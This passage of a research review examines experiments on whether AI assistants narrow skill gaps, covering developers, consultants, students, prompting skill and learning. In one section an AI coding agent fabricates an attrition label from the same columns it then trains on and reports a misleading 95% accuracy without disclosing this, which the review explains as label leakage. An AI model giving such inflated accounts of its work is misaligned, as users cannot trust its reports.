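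Cruces and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the tasks. They say that education made no difference to results without AI in the British experiment, so there was no gap to close. The 2023 draft only partly supports this, because British participants with degrees scored higher on all three tasks, though the difference was statistically significant only for the hardest one. The samples also differed. Haslberger and colleagues recruited only people who already had a ChatGPT account in spring 2023, when about 16% of the people the survey company asked had one. People without degrees who had signed up that early were probably more comfortable with technology than most.

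The models in the two experiments were also two years apart. Later models can do more of a task by themselves, so they should narrow the gap between skilled and less skilled users more on short tasks like these. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether this is why their results differ.

### When stronger people gained more

Cruces and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenues and profits, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost.

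This is the opposite of levelling, and the difference in tasks may explain it. A support worker can send the AI's suggested sentence straight to the customer, but a shop owner has to judge whether its advice suits the shop, find the money and carry it out. An owner with poor judgement can act on bad advice or carry out good advice badly, and could end up worse off than with no advice. In addition, the outcome measured was profit, which depends on many things besides the quality of the AI's text.

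Roldan found that stronger debaters in a university competition also gained more from AI. Debaters, too, have to choose what to use and then defend it.

### Experienced developers who would not give up AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports two trials in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects (METR 2026). In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

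The developers in METR's trial had little to gain from help operating software, and they already knew the code they were changing. The result fits the pattern in which the strongest workers gain least. But METR did not test beginners on the same projects, so the trial does not show whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between beginners and experienced developers. The trial also tested early-2025 tools and quickly became out of date.

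METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Tasks that allowed AI took returning developers 18% less time and new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

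METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

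TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI sped developers up by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%. These figures may understate how much experts differ from one another, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were the most likely to be missing from the data.

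This problem affects any trial that asks people to work without a tool they rely on. If experts are more likely than beginners to refuse, a comparison will underestimate the experts' gains and make AI seem to narrow the gap between them more than it does. If beginners are more likely to refuse because they can't do the work alone, the comparison will underestimate their gains instead. Studies of usage records don't require anyone to give up AI, but they usually lack a control group.

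### How the measure changes the answer

The table sets out what the results of these studies imply for the ratio between the groups and for the difference.

| Study | Groups compared | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Lowest and highest fifth of support staff | Narrower | Narrower |
| Noy and Zhang | Writers with low and high first grades | Narrower | Narrower |
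| Cui and colleagues | Developers with low and high earlier output | Narrower, but could be chance | Probably wider |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Lower and upper half of consultants, shoe task | Narrower, but overstated | Narrower, but overstated |
| Haslberger and colleagues | People with and without degrees | Slightly narrower | About the same |
| Cruces and colleagues | More and less educated adults | Narrower | Narrower by three quarters |

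For Haslberger and colleagues, the ratio shrinks only because adding equal points to unequal scores makes them proportionally closer.

Quality scores also have an upper limit. A grader using a seven-point scale cannot record that a very good press release has become excellent, so strong writers may improve in ways that the grades don't reflect. Problems solved per hour have no such limit, which makes the support study stronger evidence of levelling than studies that rely on grades. Time taken has no such limit either, and Noy and Zhang found no levelling in it, since good and poor writers saved about the same number of minutes.

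Most of these tasks were also short and included all the information people needed. Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks fitted into a short prompt and did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their jobs, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. On work that depends on knowing the business, such as the office manager's invoices, people with that knowledge should keep more of their lead than they did in the experiments.

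*AI Narrows Performance Gaps* raises the broader objection that these studies give everyone the same task, while workers in real jobs do different ones. If an employer finds that staff without degrees can now answer the boss's email as well as graduates can, it might give them more of that work and pay them better. Or it might have an AI agent write the replies and keep the graduates for problems the agent can't solve. Both decisions are compatible with the Argentine result, but they would have opposite effects on the pay gap.

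## Experiments in which people do technical work outside their training

In most experiments on AI assistants, people did a kind of work they already knew. To measure gains on unfamiliar work, researchers have given people data analysis or programming tasks that their jobs do not involve. People usually get further on these tasks with AI than without it, but they may still get the wrong result, and they may be no better at doing the work by themselves afterwards.

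### Consultants doing data scientists' work

For *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024 to do work that the firm would normally give to data scientists, who specialize in programming and statistics. All the consultants had degrees, but more than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and had about 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The others had similar training in using Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Of the 573 consultants who began, 487 submitted work on both assigned tasks.

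Each consultant was given two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, which resembled the office manager's, consultants had to write a Python program to clean and join two files about customers and orders, then find the five customers with the highest average cost in a certain period. In the statistics task, they looked for mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpreted charts and calculated probabilities. The prediction task gave them past football results and asked how predictable each match had been. The researchers designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would give a wrong answer on its own.

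For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants' average scores were below the data scientists'.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

These are large gains. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, described consultants with ChatGPT as doing as well as the data scientists on the coding task, but the newer version concludes that they did not. Neither version can show whether ChatGPT narrows the gap between the two groups when both use it, because the data scientists had to work without it. If ChatGPT had raised the data scientists' coding scores by 20 points, for example, the consultants would have been 34 points behind.

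The coding score also makes the consultants look closer to a usable answer than they were. Finding the right five customers took ten correct steps, and the score counts correct steps, weighted by difficulty. Among consultants who submitted the coding task, only five of the 167 with ChatGPT and none of the 133 without it found the right customers. Some probably ran out of time. But a program that gets nine steps right and misses one kind of junk entry can list the wrong customer, and the office manager would need the right ones.

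ChatGPT helped most on the coding task, although the comparison is rough because the three scores are on different scales. One would expect this result if the tool mainly replaces operating skill. The researchers had told the consultants how to treat missing, junk and duplicate entries, so that the task would test whether they could write working code rather than whether they knew how to clean data. The prediction task left more to the consultants, who had to choose a method and decide what "predictable" should mean.

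Wiles and colleagues also compared consultants by self-reported coding experience. The next table again shows points below the data scientists' average. The figures for people who had never coded are approximate because they are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Group | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never coded, without ChatGPT | 71 | 45 | 43 |
| Never coded, with ChatGPT | 16 | 14 | 34 |
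| Competent coder, without ChatGPT | 56 | 21 | 47 |
| Competent coder, with ChatGPT | 5 | 5 | 20 |

On the statistics task, ChatGPT shrank the gap between competent coders and people who had never coded from 24 points to about 8. On the coding task, both groups gained more than 50 points and the gap hardly changed. On the prediction task, competent coders did no better than the others when neither had ChatGPT, but were 14 points ahead when both had it. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, ChatGPT narrowed the gap where the questions were fixed and widened it where people had to decide how to approach the problem.

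ChatGPT also saved about 9 of 78 minutes on the coding task and 14 of 68 on the prediction task, but no time on the statistics task.

Using ChatGPT did not teach the consultants where it fails. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to answer certain questions correctly, such as how to split a ten-dollar bill fairly among people who had bought items at different prices. On four questions that GPT-4 could not answer, consultants who had just used it rated its chance of being correct 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not.

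### How a worthless model can look accurate

The coding task had a right answer that the researchers knew. Data analysis often has no such answer to compare with. Ma and colleagues, for example, had 20 people predict which employees would leave a company. The participants all worked at one large technology company, five as data scientists and the rest as software engineers, product managers and designers. Their AI agent was GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

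A predictive model learns from past cases in which the outcome is known. The column that holds the outcome is the label, which in this case would say who left. The data had no such column. The steps below follow the agent's way around this, with invented columns and numbers:

1. The file describes 1,000 employees, including how much they work in the evenings and how much time they spend with their manager. The agent needs a label, so it makes one up. It marks everyone who works many evenings and rarely sees their manager as a "leaver", which covers 150 people.
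2. It trains a model to predict who is marked as a leaver. Among the information it gives the model are evening work and time with the manager, the two columns it used to make the label.
3. It tests the model on 200 employees whose data it had held back. The model has worked out the rule from step 1 and gets 190 of them right, so the agent reports an accuracy of 95%.

This is label leakage, in which information that determines the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it. Testing on held-back employees normally exposes a model that has only memorised its training data, but it doesn't help here, because the agent labelled those employees by the same rule. If 80 of the 1,000 people later resigned, 12 among the 150 marked as leavers and 68 among the other 850, the resignation rate would be 8% in both groups, and the model would not help predict who will resign.

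In a sound prototype, the label would be clearly described as a stand-in and made from information that the model does not see, and the accuracy would be presented only as a demonstration until the company supplies records of who left. Users can recognise the problem without programming if they ask how the agent decided who counted as a leaver, or wonder why resignations seem so easy to predict.

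Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and twelve novices by their self-rated experience and skill in data science. They graded each notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) for completeness and for validity, which included whether it dealt with the missing label and avoided leakage. They also asked participants about their own models, for example which information the models used.

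| Result | Experts | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran all the code and produced example output | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Built a model with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |

The novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete on average. The experts' work was slightly more valid, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The clearest difference was in understanding, though three of the eight experts scored zero on it. One of them had handed the work to three subagents (agents started by the main agent) and ran out of time before reviewing it.

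How people worked seems to have mattered a great deal. Across all 20 people, those who left more decisions to the agent had more complete notebooks and understood them less. One designer gave the agent only two prompts, first pasting in the whole brief and later asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. The notebook was 100% complete, but the designer's understanding score was zero. Another designer spent the session asking the agent questions and built almost nothing. An expert data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but had finished only an eighth of the task.

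The 30-minute limit favoured people who delegated. The company had used this exercise to hire data scientists and gave applicants several days to do it. With a day, the experts might have finished and the gap in validity might have grown, since they were the ones who asked whether the data could support the conclusions. The experiment also can't show that delegating causes poor understanding, because people chose how to work.

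Expertise did not reliably protect people from leakage. None of the 11 people whose models had leakage noticed it, and four of them were experts. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided it were data scientists. Two participants had the agent review its own work, but both submitted complete notebooks without finding out about the leakage.

Part of the problem is that people miss errors when they read an analysis. In another exercise, participants reviewed someone else's notebook without AI. Most spotted mistakes that were visible in the text, but nobody noticed that one passage discussed what a negative relationship would mean when the figures showed almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.005). A better agent could do this kind of checking, and could point out the missing records before anyone builds a model on the data. Novices would then benefit most, since the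 experts sometimes catch such mistakes themselves.

Until then, novices have few warning signs. Participants who trusted AI more at the start ended the session more confident in their output, but their notebooks were no better.

### Doing it again without AI

An office manager who can always use an agent may never need to write a formula. Learning still matters if she has to spot the agent's mistakes. It may also affect her pay, since an employer has less reason to reward a skill that any colleague can get from the same software.

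After their experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants five technical questions and told them not to use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did no better than the others. For instance, about 35% of each group knew how to filter rows in Python, although many had spent up to 90 minutes on a Python task. The test gave no sign that the ChatGPT group had learned anything, but it is weak evidence that they learned nothing, because it had only five questions and one of them, about the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, was so easy that 91% of the control group got it right.

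In its own 2024 summary of the experiment, BCG answered the question of whether generative AI could help workers expand their capabilities with "an unequivocal yes". The researchers now call the upskilling temporary. Both descriptions are fair, because BCG was describing what consultants could do with ChatGPT, while the researchers were describing what the consultants could do after losing access to it.

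Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more thoroughly. They work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

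The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. One likely reason is that the developers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, they ran into an average of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, and some of those errors involved ideas that the quiz tested.

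Some developers lost nothing by using AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
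| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the developers who had no AI, and finished only one to three minutes faster than those developers, who took 25 minutes. The four who had the AI write everything saved the most time but learned little. The four who kept asking it to fix their errors were the slowest and had the lowest scores.

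These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working. People who ask why the code works may already be better learners. To find out whether the questions help, researchers would have to tell some people to ask them. The quiz also came right after the task, so it is weak evidence of what the developers would remember a month later. The developers used the assistant through a chat window. The Decoder, a news site about AI, points out that agents need less human involvement and could make the loss worse.

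In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did programming tasks with or without AI. On one task, students with AI took about 6 minutes and those without it took more than 11. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with it. On a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering code is not the same as understanding it, but the students without AI also scored higher on the quiz as a whole.

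Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain in learning rather than a loss. They let some students use AI while studying, then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. These students were trying to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin had told their developers to work as quickly as possible, which may explain much of the difference in results.

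A review of such trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), suggests another explanation. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, the gains went mostly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. The review also describes trials with a total of 1,222 people in which AI improved results at first but harmed later work without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose what to ask for in all these studies, so they share the weakness of the table above. Even so, in all of them, people who got finished answers from an AI tended to learn less than people who got explanations.

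Using AI in place of practice could widen the gap in what people can do unaided, even while AI narrows the gap in what they produce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Skill tended to grow more slowly among users whose records suggested that AI had replaced practice. This did not hold for users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that forbid AI. The data are observational, so the slower growth may have other causes, such as fading interest.

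Support staff in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seemed to learn from their assistant, but only after about three months, and they handled similar customer problems every day. An office manager who matches invoices once a month gets much less practice. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about seven chances to practise before they master a single piece of knowledge.

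### A trial with 2,556 non-coders

All of these experiments are fairly small, and most of the participants were consultants, developers or students. A much larger trial took place on 7 and 8 August 2026 at an Indian IT services firm. Bennett and colleagues (2026) preregistered its design with the American Economic Association in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomised 2,556 "non-coders" from departments such as sales and marketing, 2,713 developers, and 1,537 technical leaders whom they call experts. They expected about 5,000 of these 6,806 employees to attend.

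Each participant worked for two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. In these tasks, participants added features to the firm's own document-management program. Its code had never been published online, so it could not have been in the AI models' training data. Participants could submit their code as often as they liked. Hidden tests checked each submission, and participants saw only how many tests it had passed. The main outcome is the share of test points they earned.

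The researchers varied two things at random:

| What varied | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Access to AI | None; a weaker assistant (GitHub Copilot with Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku); or a stronger one (Copilot with Haiku and the larger models Sonnet and Opus) |
| Form of the instructions | In one block, a formal assignment with every rule spelled out; in the other, the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague describes what they need |

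Both forms contain everything needed to pass the tests, but in the interview version somebody has to work out the requirements from ordinary conversation, as the programmer did when the office manager asked for a customer list.

Bennett and colleagues registered nine hypotheses. They expect AI to raise scores, the stronger assistant more than the weaker one, and to help less when the instructions come as an interview. In six of the hypotheses, they predict skill complementarity, meaning that AI will help people more if they have more coding knowledge, years of experience, time spent coding at work, knowledge of AI, reasoning ability or working memory. They also expect AI to raise the value of reasoning ability and working memory more than that of coding knowledge and experience.

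They had published no results by early December 2026. The design does make it possible to say what different results would mean.

Every non-coder had AI, because the researchers thought it unfair to ask people who can't code to do these tasks without it. They count a non-coder's score without AI as zero, so the entire score with AI counts as a gain. The difference between developers and non-coders therefore shrinks only if non-coders score more with AI than developers gain from it. Suppose developers score 0.5 without AI and 0.75 with it. If non-coders score 0.35 with AI, the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they score 0.2, it rises to 0.55, even though they also gained from AI. A few non-coders could probably have passed some tests alone, so counting them all as zero somewhat overstates their gain.

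Bennett and colleagues also had the same AI models attempt every task with no person involved. Comparing the results shows whether non-coders, who can't read the code, still add something by describing the problem, trying the program and asking again. The researchers had already removed tasks that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, leaving those where people can make a difference, so non-coders would probably score higher on the firm's ordinary mix of work.

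If AI helps much less with interviews than with formal assignments, people are still needed to turn vague wishes into exact requirements. It would be especially interesting if non-coders lost less than developers when working from interviews, because sales staff spend much of their time working out what customers want. If the form of the instructions makes no difference, the models can already handle ordinary conversation. This result would still not cover cases like the office manager's arrangement by phone, which no transcript contains.

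A finding that AI helps coders more would be strong evidence of complementarity, because scores are capped at 1 and people who already do well have little room to improve. A finding that non-coders catch up would be harder to apply to office work. Non-coders in the experiment can see how many tests passed after every attempt and keep asking the agent for changes until the number rises, while an office manager with a list of unpaid invoices has no such count.

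The comparison between the two assistants may matter most in the long run. If non-coders come closer to developers' performance with the stronger assistant than with the weaker one, better models should keep narrowing the gap. If reasoning ability also predicts the remaining differences better than coding knowledge does, programmers would lose part of their advantage to people who solve new problems quickly.

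## Studies of whether instructing an AI is itself a skill

Natural-language interfaces let people use software without knowing formulas or code, but they still have to write instructions, or prompts. If some people are reliably better at this than others, plain language may have replaced one computer skill with another.

Some people may get better results from the same AI because they know which wording works well with it, such as telling it to think step by step. Others may know exactly what they want and mention details that other people leave out, or may notice a mistake and ask for the right correction. Knowing the wording is a new form of operating skill, and it loses its value once models stop needing it. A clear goal and careful checking would help just as much with a human programmer, so their value should last longer. Most studies measure a mixture of these abilities.

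### Who does well at vibe coding

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 university students in Zurich for *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. The students typed instructions to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and could try the program it built but never see the code. They worked from sample programs instead of written descriptions, so they had to describe what they saw. One sample was a meal planner. Another was a toy program whose labels gave no clue to its purpose, so the AI could not fill gaps by guessing what such a program usually does.

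The students also took a test of computer-science knowledge not tied to any one programming language and a test of general reasoning, and they wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. The table shows the correlation between each result and the quality of the programs they built, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with program quality | Correlation after adjusting for reasoning |
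| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-science knowledge | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (could be chance) |

Thorgeirsson and colleagues put computer-science knowledge and writing into one model and found that each predicted higher scores when the other was held constant. The programs scored 0.45 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Students one standard deviation better at computer science scored about 0.07 higher, and those one standard deviation better at writing scored about 0.05 higher. Together the two measures explained 21% of the variation in scores.

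Surprisingly, computer-science knowledge helped people who could not see any code. The researchers suggest that computer-science courses teach people to break a problem into parts and give them useful vocabulary. Experience with AI does not explain the result, because students who knew more computer science used language models no more often than the others. Frequent users of language models built slightly worse programs (a correlation of −0.26). They also wrote worse essays, perhaps because weaker writers rely on AI more or because heavy use weakens writing.

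Better writers also wrote better prompts, according to a grader who saw neither their essays nor their programs, and people with better prompts built better programs. Writing skill mattered no more for the toy program than when students added features to a realistic program. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had expected it to matter most for the toy program, where the AI had the least information to work with.

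The adjustment for general reasoning is imperfect because the reasoning test was short and not very consistent, so some of the table's association with computer-science knowledge may still reflect general ability. The sample also excluded the people who might need plain language most, since every student had passed an introductory programming course, had used AI for programming and spoke advanced English. Above all, the study had no comparison without AI. Computer-science knowledge would surely matter far more if people had to write the code by hand, so its modest role here is compatible with AI greatly narrowing the gap between programmers and others.

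### Ability with AI and ability without it

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined whether the people who do well with AI are simply those who do well without it. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others while chatting with one of two AI models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

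People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and chatting with Llama raised it by about 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

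Riedl and Weidmann then estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The two were correlated, at up to 0.64, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability working alone. People who were weak alone gained most from AI, which shrank the gap in ability by about 59%. Differences in the ability to work with AI also began to matter.

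Part of the ability to work with AI seems to be social. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the AI had and lacked did better when working with it, but no better when working alone. The office manager needs a similar awareness to decide which facts to give an agent. But exam questions have one right answer and supply all the facts, so they do little to test this awareness. Working with AI also involves deciding whether to trust its answer or one's own, which is checking rather than prompting. Both models date from 2024, and a current model would answer most such questions correctly without help.

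Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, use the term "AI Interaction Competence" for the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine them over several rounds. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. Everyone then took an exam, so the study measures how much people learned with AI rather than how much they produced with it.

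The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others averaged 0.48. Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than those with low grades, nor did students who already knew the subject gain more than those who didn't. Students with high interaction competence did gain more. Beginners with this competence did especially well with ChatGPT, while beginners without it gained much less.

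The result depends on how Anand and Idan measured the competence, which they describe inconsistently. They list it among the abilities that students rated themselves on in a survey, but then write that they inferred it from behaviour. A self-rating may partly reflect confidence or interest in the subject, since the students were studying language models. More students also dropped out of the group without AI (20 against 9), which makes the averages harder to compare.

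### Can short training close the gap?

Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, but no group in their experiment received such training. Instead, they tested giving some of the beginners using ChatGPT a roadmap, which listed the main topics in a suggested order. Another group of beginners had to study for an extra hour a day.

| Beginners using ChatGPT | Average exam score | Spread (standard deviation) |
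| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra help | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Extra hour a day | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Roadmap | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The roadmap cut the spread by about a third and raised the average, although the rise could be due to chance. It seems to have helped students with low interaction competence most, but that evidence is also weak because the 179 students were split into six groups, leaving few in each. The roadmap listed what beginners could ask about but gave no advice on wording, which suggests that part of their "interaction" problem was ignorance of the subject.

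Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing training itself. In their field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, everyone had the same AI tool, and some were trained to treat it as a thinking partner. The training was associated with better individual documents, mainly among the people who produced the best ones. Another group had to use the AI jointly in pairs, following a fixed procedure, and produced far fewer documents, of lower quality. Training in how to work with AI may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak workers, while a list of what to ask may narrow it, but the two studies' settings are too different to be sure.

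### What people change when the model improves

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much it matters whether people adapt their prompts when a better model arrives. They randomly assigned online participants to one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. In one experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a given picture as closely as possible. In the other, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts.

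The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. Because the prompts were the same, any improvement came from the model. The rest of the difference between the two groups came from people writing different prompts for the newer model.

| Share of the gain from the newer model | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompts, better model | 51% | 93% |
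| People's new prompts | 48% | 7% (could be chance) |

The users contributed a lot when there was a fixed target and little when many results would do. The office manager's list of unpaid invoices has a fixed target, like the picture, since each customer either belongs on it or doesn't.

People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did. The proportion of nouns and adjectives stayed the same, which means they were adding description rather than clever phrasing. Their prompts brought no benefit when run through DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could use it. They worked this out in less than 25 minutes without being taught. A skill people can pick up so quickly is unlikely to give anyone a lasting advantage.

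In both tasks, the newer model improved the worst results roughly twice as much as the best. This difference came mainly from the model itself, and the gains from new prompts did not differ detectably between good and bad results. The experiments therefore give no sign that only expert prompters benefited from adapting their prompts. They also cannot show whether weak prompters caught up, because the researchers compared the spread of results in different groups and did not measure anyone's skill beforehand.

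In another version of the experiment, GPT-4 secretly rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3. The logos were about as good as before, but the gain in the copying task fell by 58%. GPT-4 had no access to the target picture, so it added details that were not in it.

Results for text and code also suggest that wording matters less than it did, though the decline is uneven. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested standard techniques, such as adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, on 218 programming tasks. The techniques helped GPT-4o less than they helped the older GPT-3.5, and sometimes made GPT-4o's results worse, but they still helped the small model Qwen2.5 a good deal. All of these models are at least two years old.

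The level of English in a prompt can also matter. Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks*, had AI models restate 164 programming problems in simpler or more advanced English, then solve them. On the stricter of two sets of tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83.5% of the problems in advanced English and 69.5% in simple English. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 88.4% and 85.4%, respectively. Some of the gap may come from information lost in the simpler versions, one of which explained a result only by saying that "some numbers are close". If the gap is real, it puts people who write in a second language at a disadvantage, but the result for Claude suggests the disadvantage can be small.

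The wording of prompts still mattered in 2026. *RLPE* (2026) describes a small model trained only to write prompts for other models. On two of three benchmarks, its prompts worked better than those written by the far larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The model that followed the prompts in training was small, and small models may need more careful instructions. The result also suggests how skill in writing prompts could stop mattering for most people, since software that writes better prompts than a leading model can probably write better prompts than an office manager.

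### Long-time users and professional developers

If instructing an AI is a skill, people should get better with practice. Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The long-time users succeeded about 10% more often, a difference of about five percentage points. The difference was about three points among conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and four points after also adjusting for model, country and type of use.

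Long-time users also brought more work to Claude and were more likely to refine a result over several rounds than to hand over the whole task. These habits may be what they learned. But the study compared different people at one point in time, and Anthropic notes that early users may have been unusual from the start and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

Departures alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, and nobody improves. New users then succeed 60% of the time on average. If half of the weaker group gives up within six months, the people who remain succeed about 63% of the time. Following the same people from their first day, including those who stop, would show whether they learn. Anthropic also had Claude itself judge whether each conversation had succeeded, and a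 conversation can look successful even if the resulting formula is wrong.

The students in Zurich who used language models most did worse at vibe coding, which also suggests that time spent with AI is a poor measure of skill. The Zurich result concerns how often people use AI and the other finding concerns how long ago they started, so the two don't contradict each other.

Professional developers describe in more detail what the skill might consist of. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and watched another 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. The developers often wrote a plan into a file before asking for code. Some teams kept shared files of instructions so the agent would follow their conventions. One developer sent routine work to a cheap model and used an expensive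 one to check important results. Latif and colleagues call this a "second, undocumented expertise", and it did not always come with seniority. One developer with 14 years of experience admitted knowing little about working with AI.

Much of this expertise is ordinary software practice. Professional teams planned, divided up work and reviewed code long before they had agents. That would explain why computer-science knowledge helped the students in Zurich, and it means trained programmers have a head start over people like the office manager.

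In the same survey, about half of the 41 respondents with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with 10% to 13% of those with less. People who read more carefully reported accepting fewer faulty pieces of code. But respondents reported both their reading habits and the faults themselves, and someone who never reads the code may miss some of its faults. When asked who benefits most from AI, 39% named senior developers and 20% named junior ones, though these are opinions rather than measurements of output.

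The researchers' own observations are stronger evidence, although they cover only 14 people recruited through the researchers' contacts. Partway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the new application. Developers who had written or deliberately read that part found it at once, whatever their job title. So did two who had typed almost none of the code but whose agent had followed their team's usual structure. Others could not find it.

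### What a better model can work out for itself

In *It was never the keyboard*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, World Bank economist Michael Lokshin (2026) argues that training people in prompting is a waste of money. Lokshin accepts that careful phrasing brought noticeably better results when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but argues that newer models infer what people mean and ask for clarification when a request is unclear. The value of knowing how to talk to a computer should therefore approach zero, while knowledge of the subject and the ability to judge the answers should matter more.

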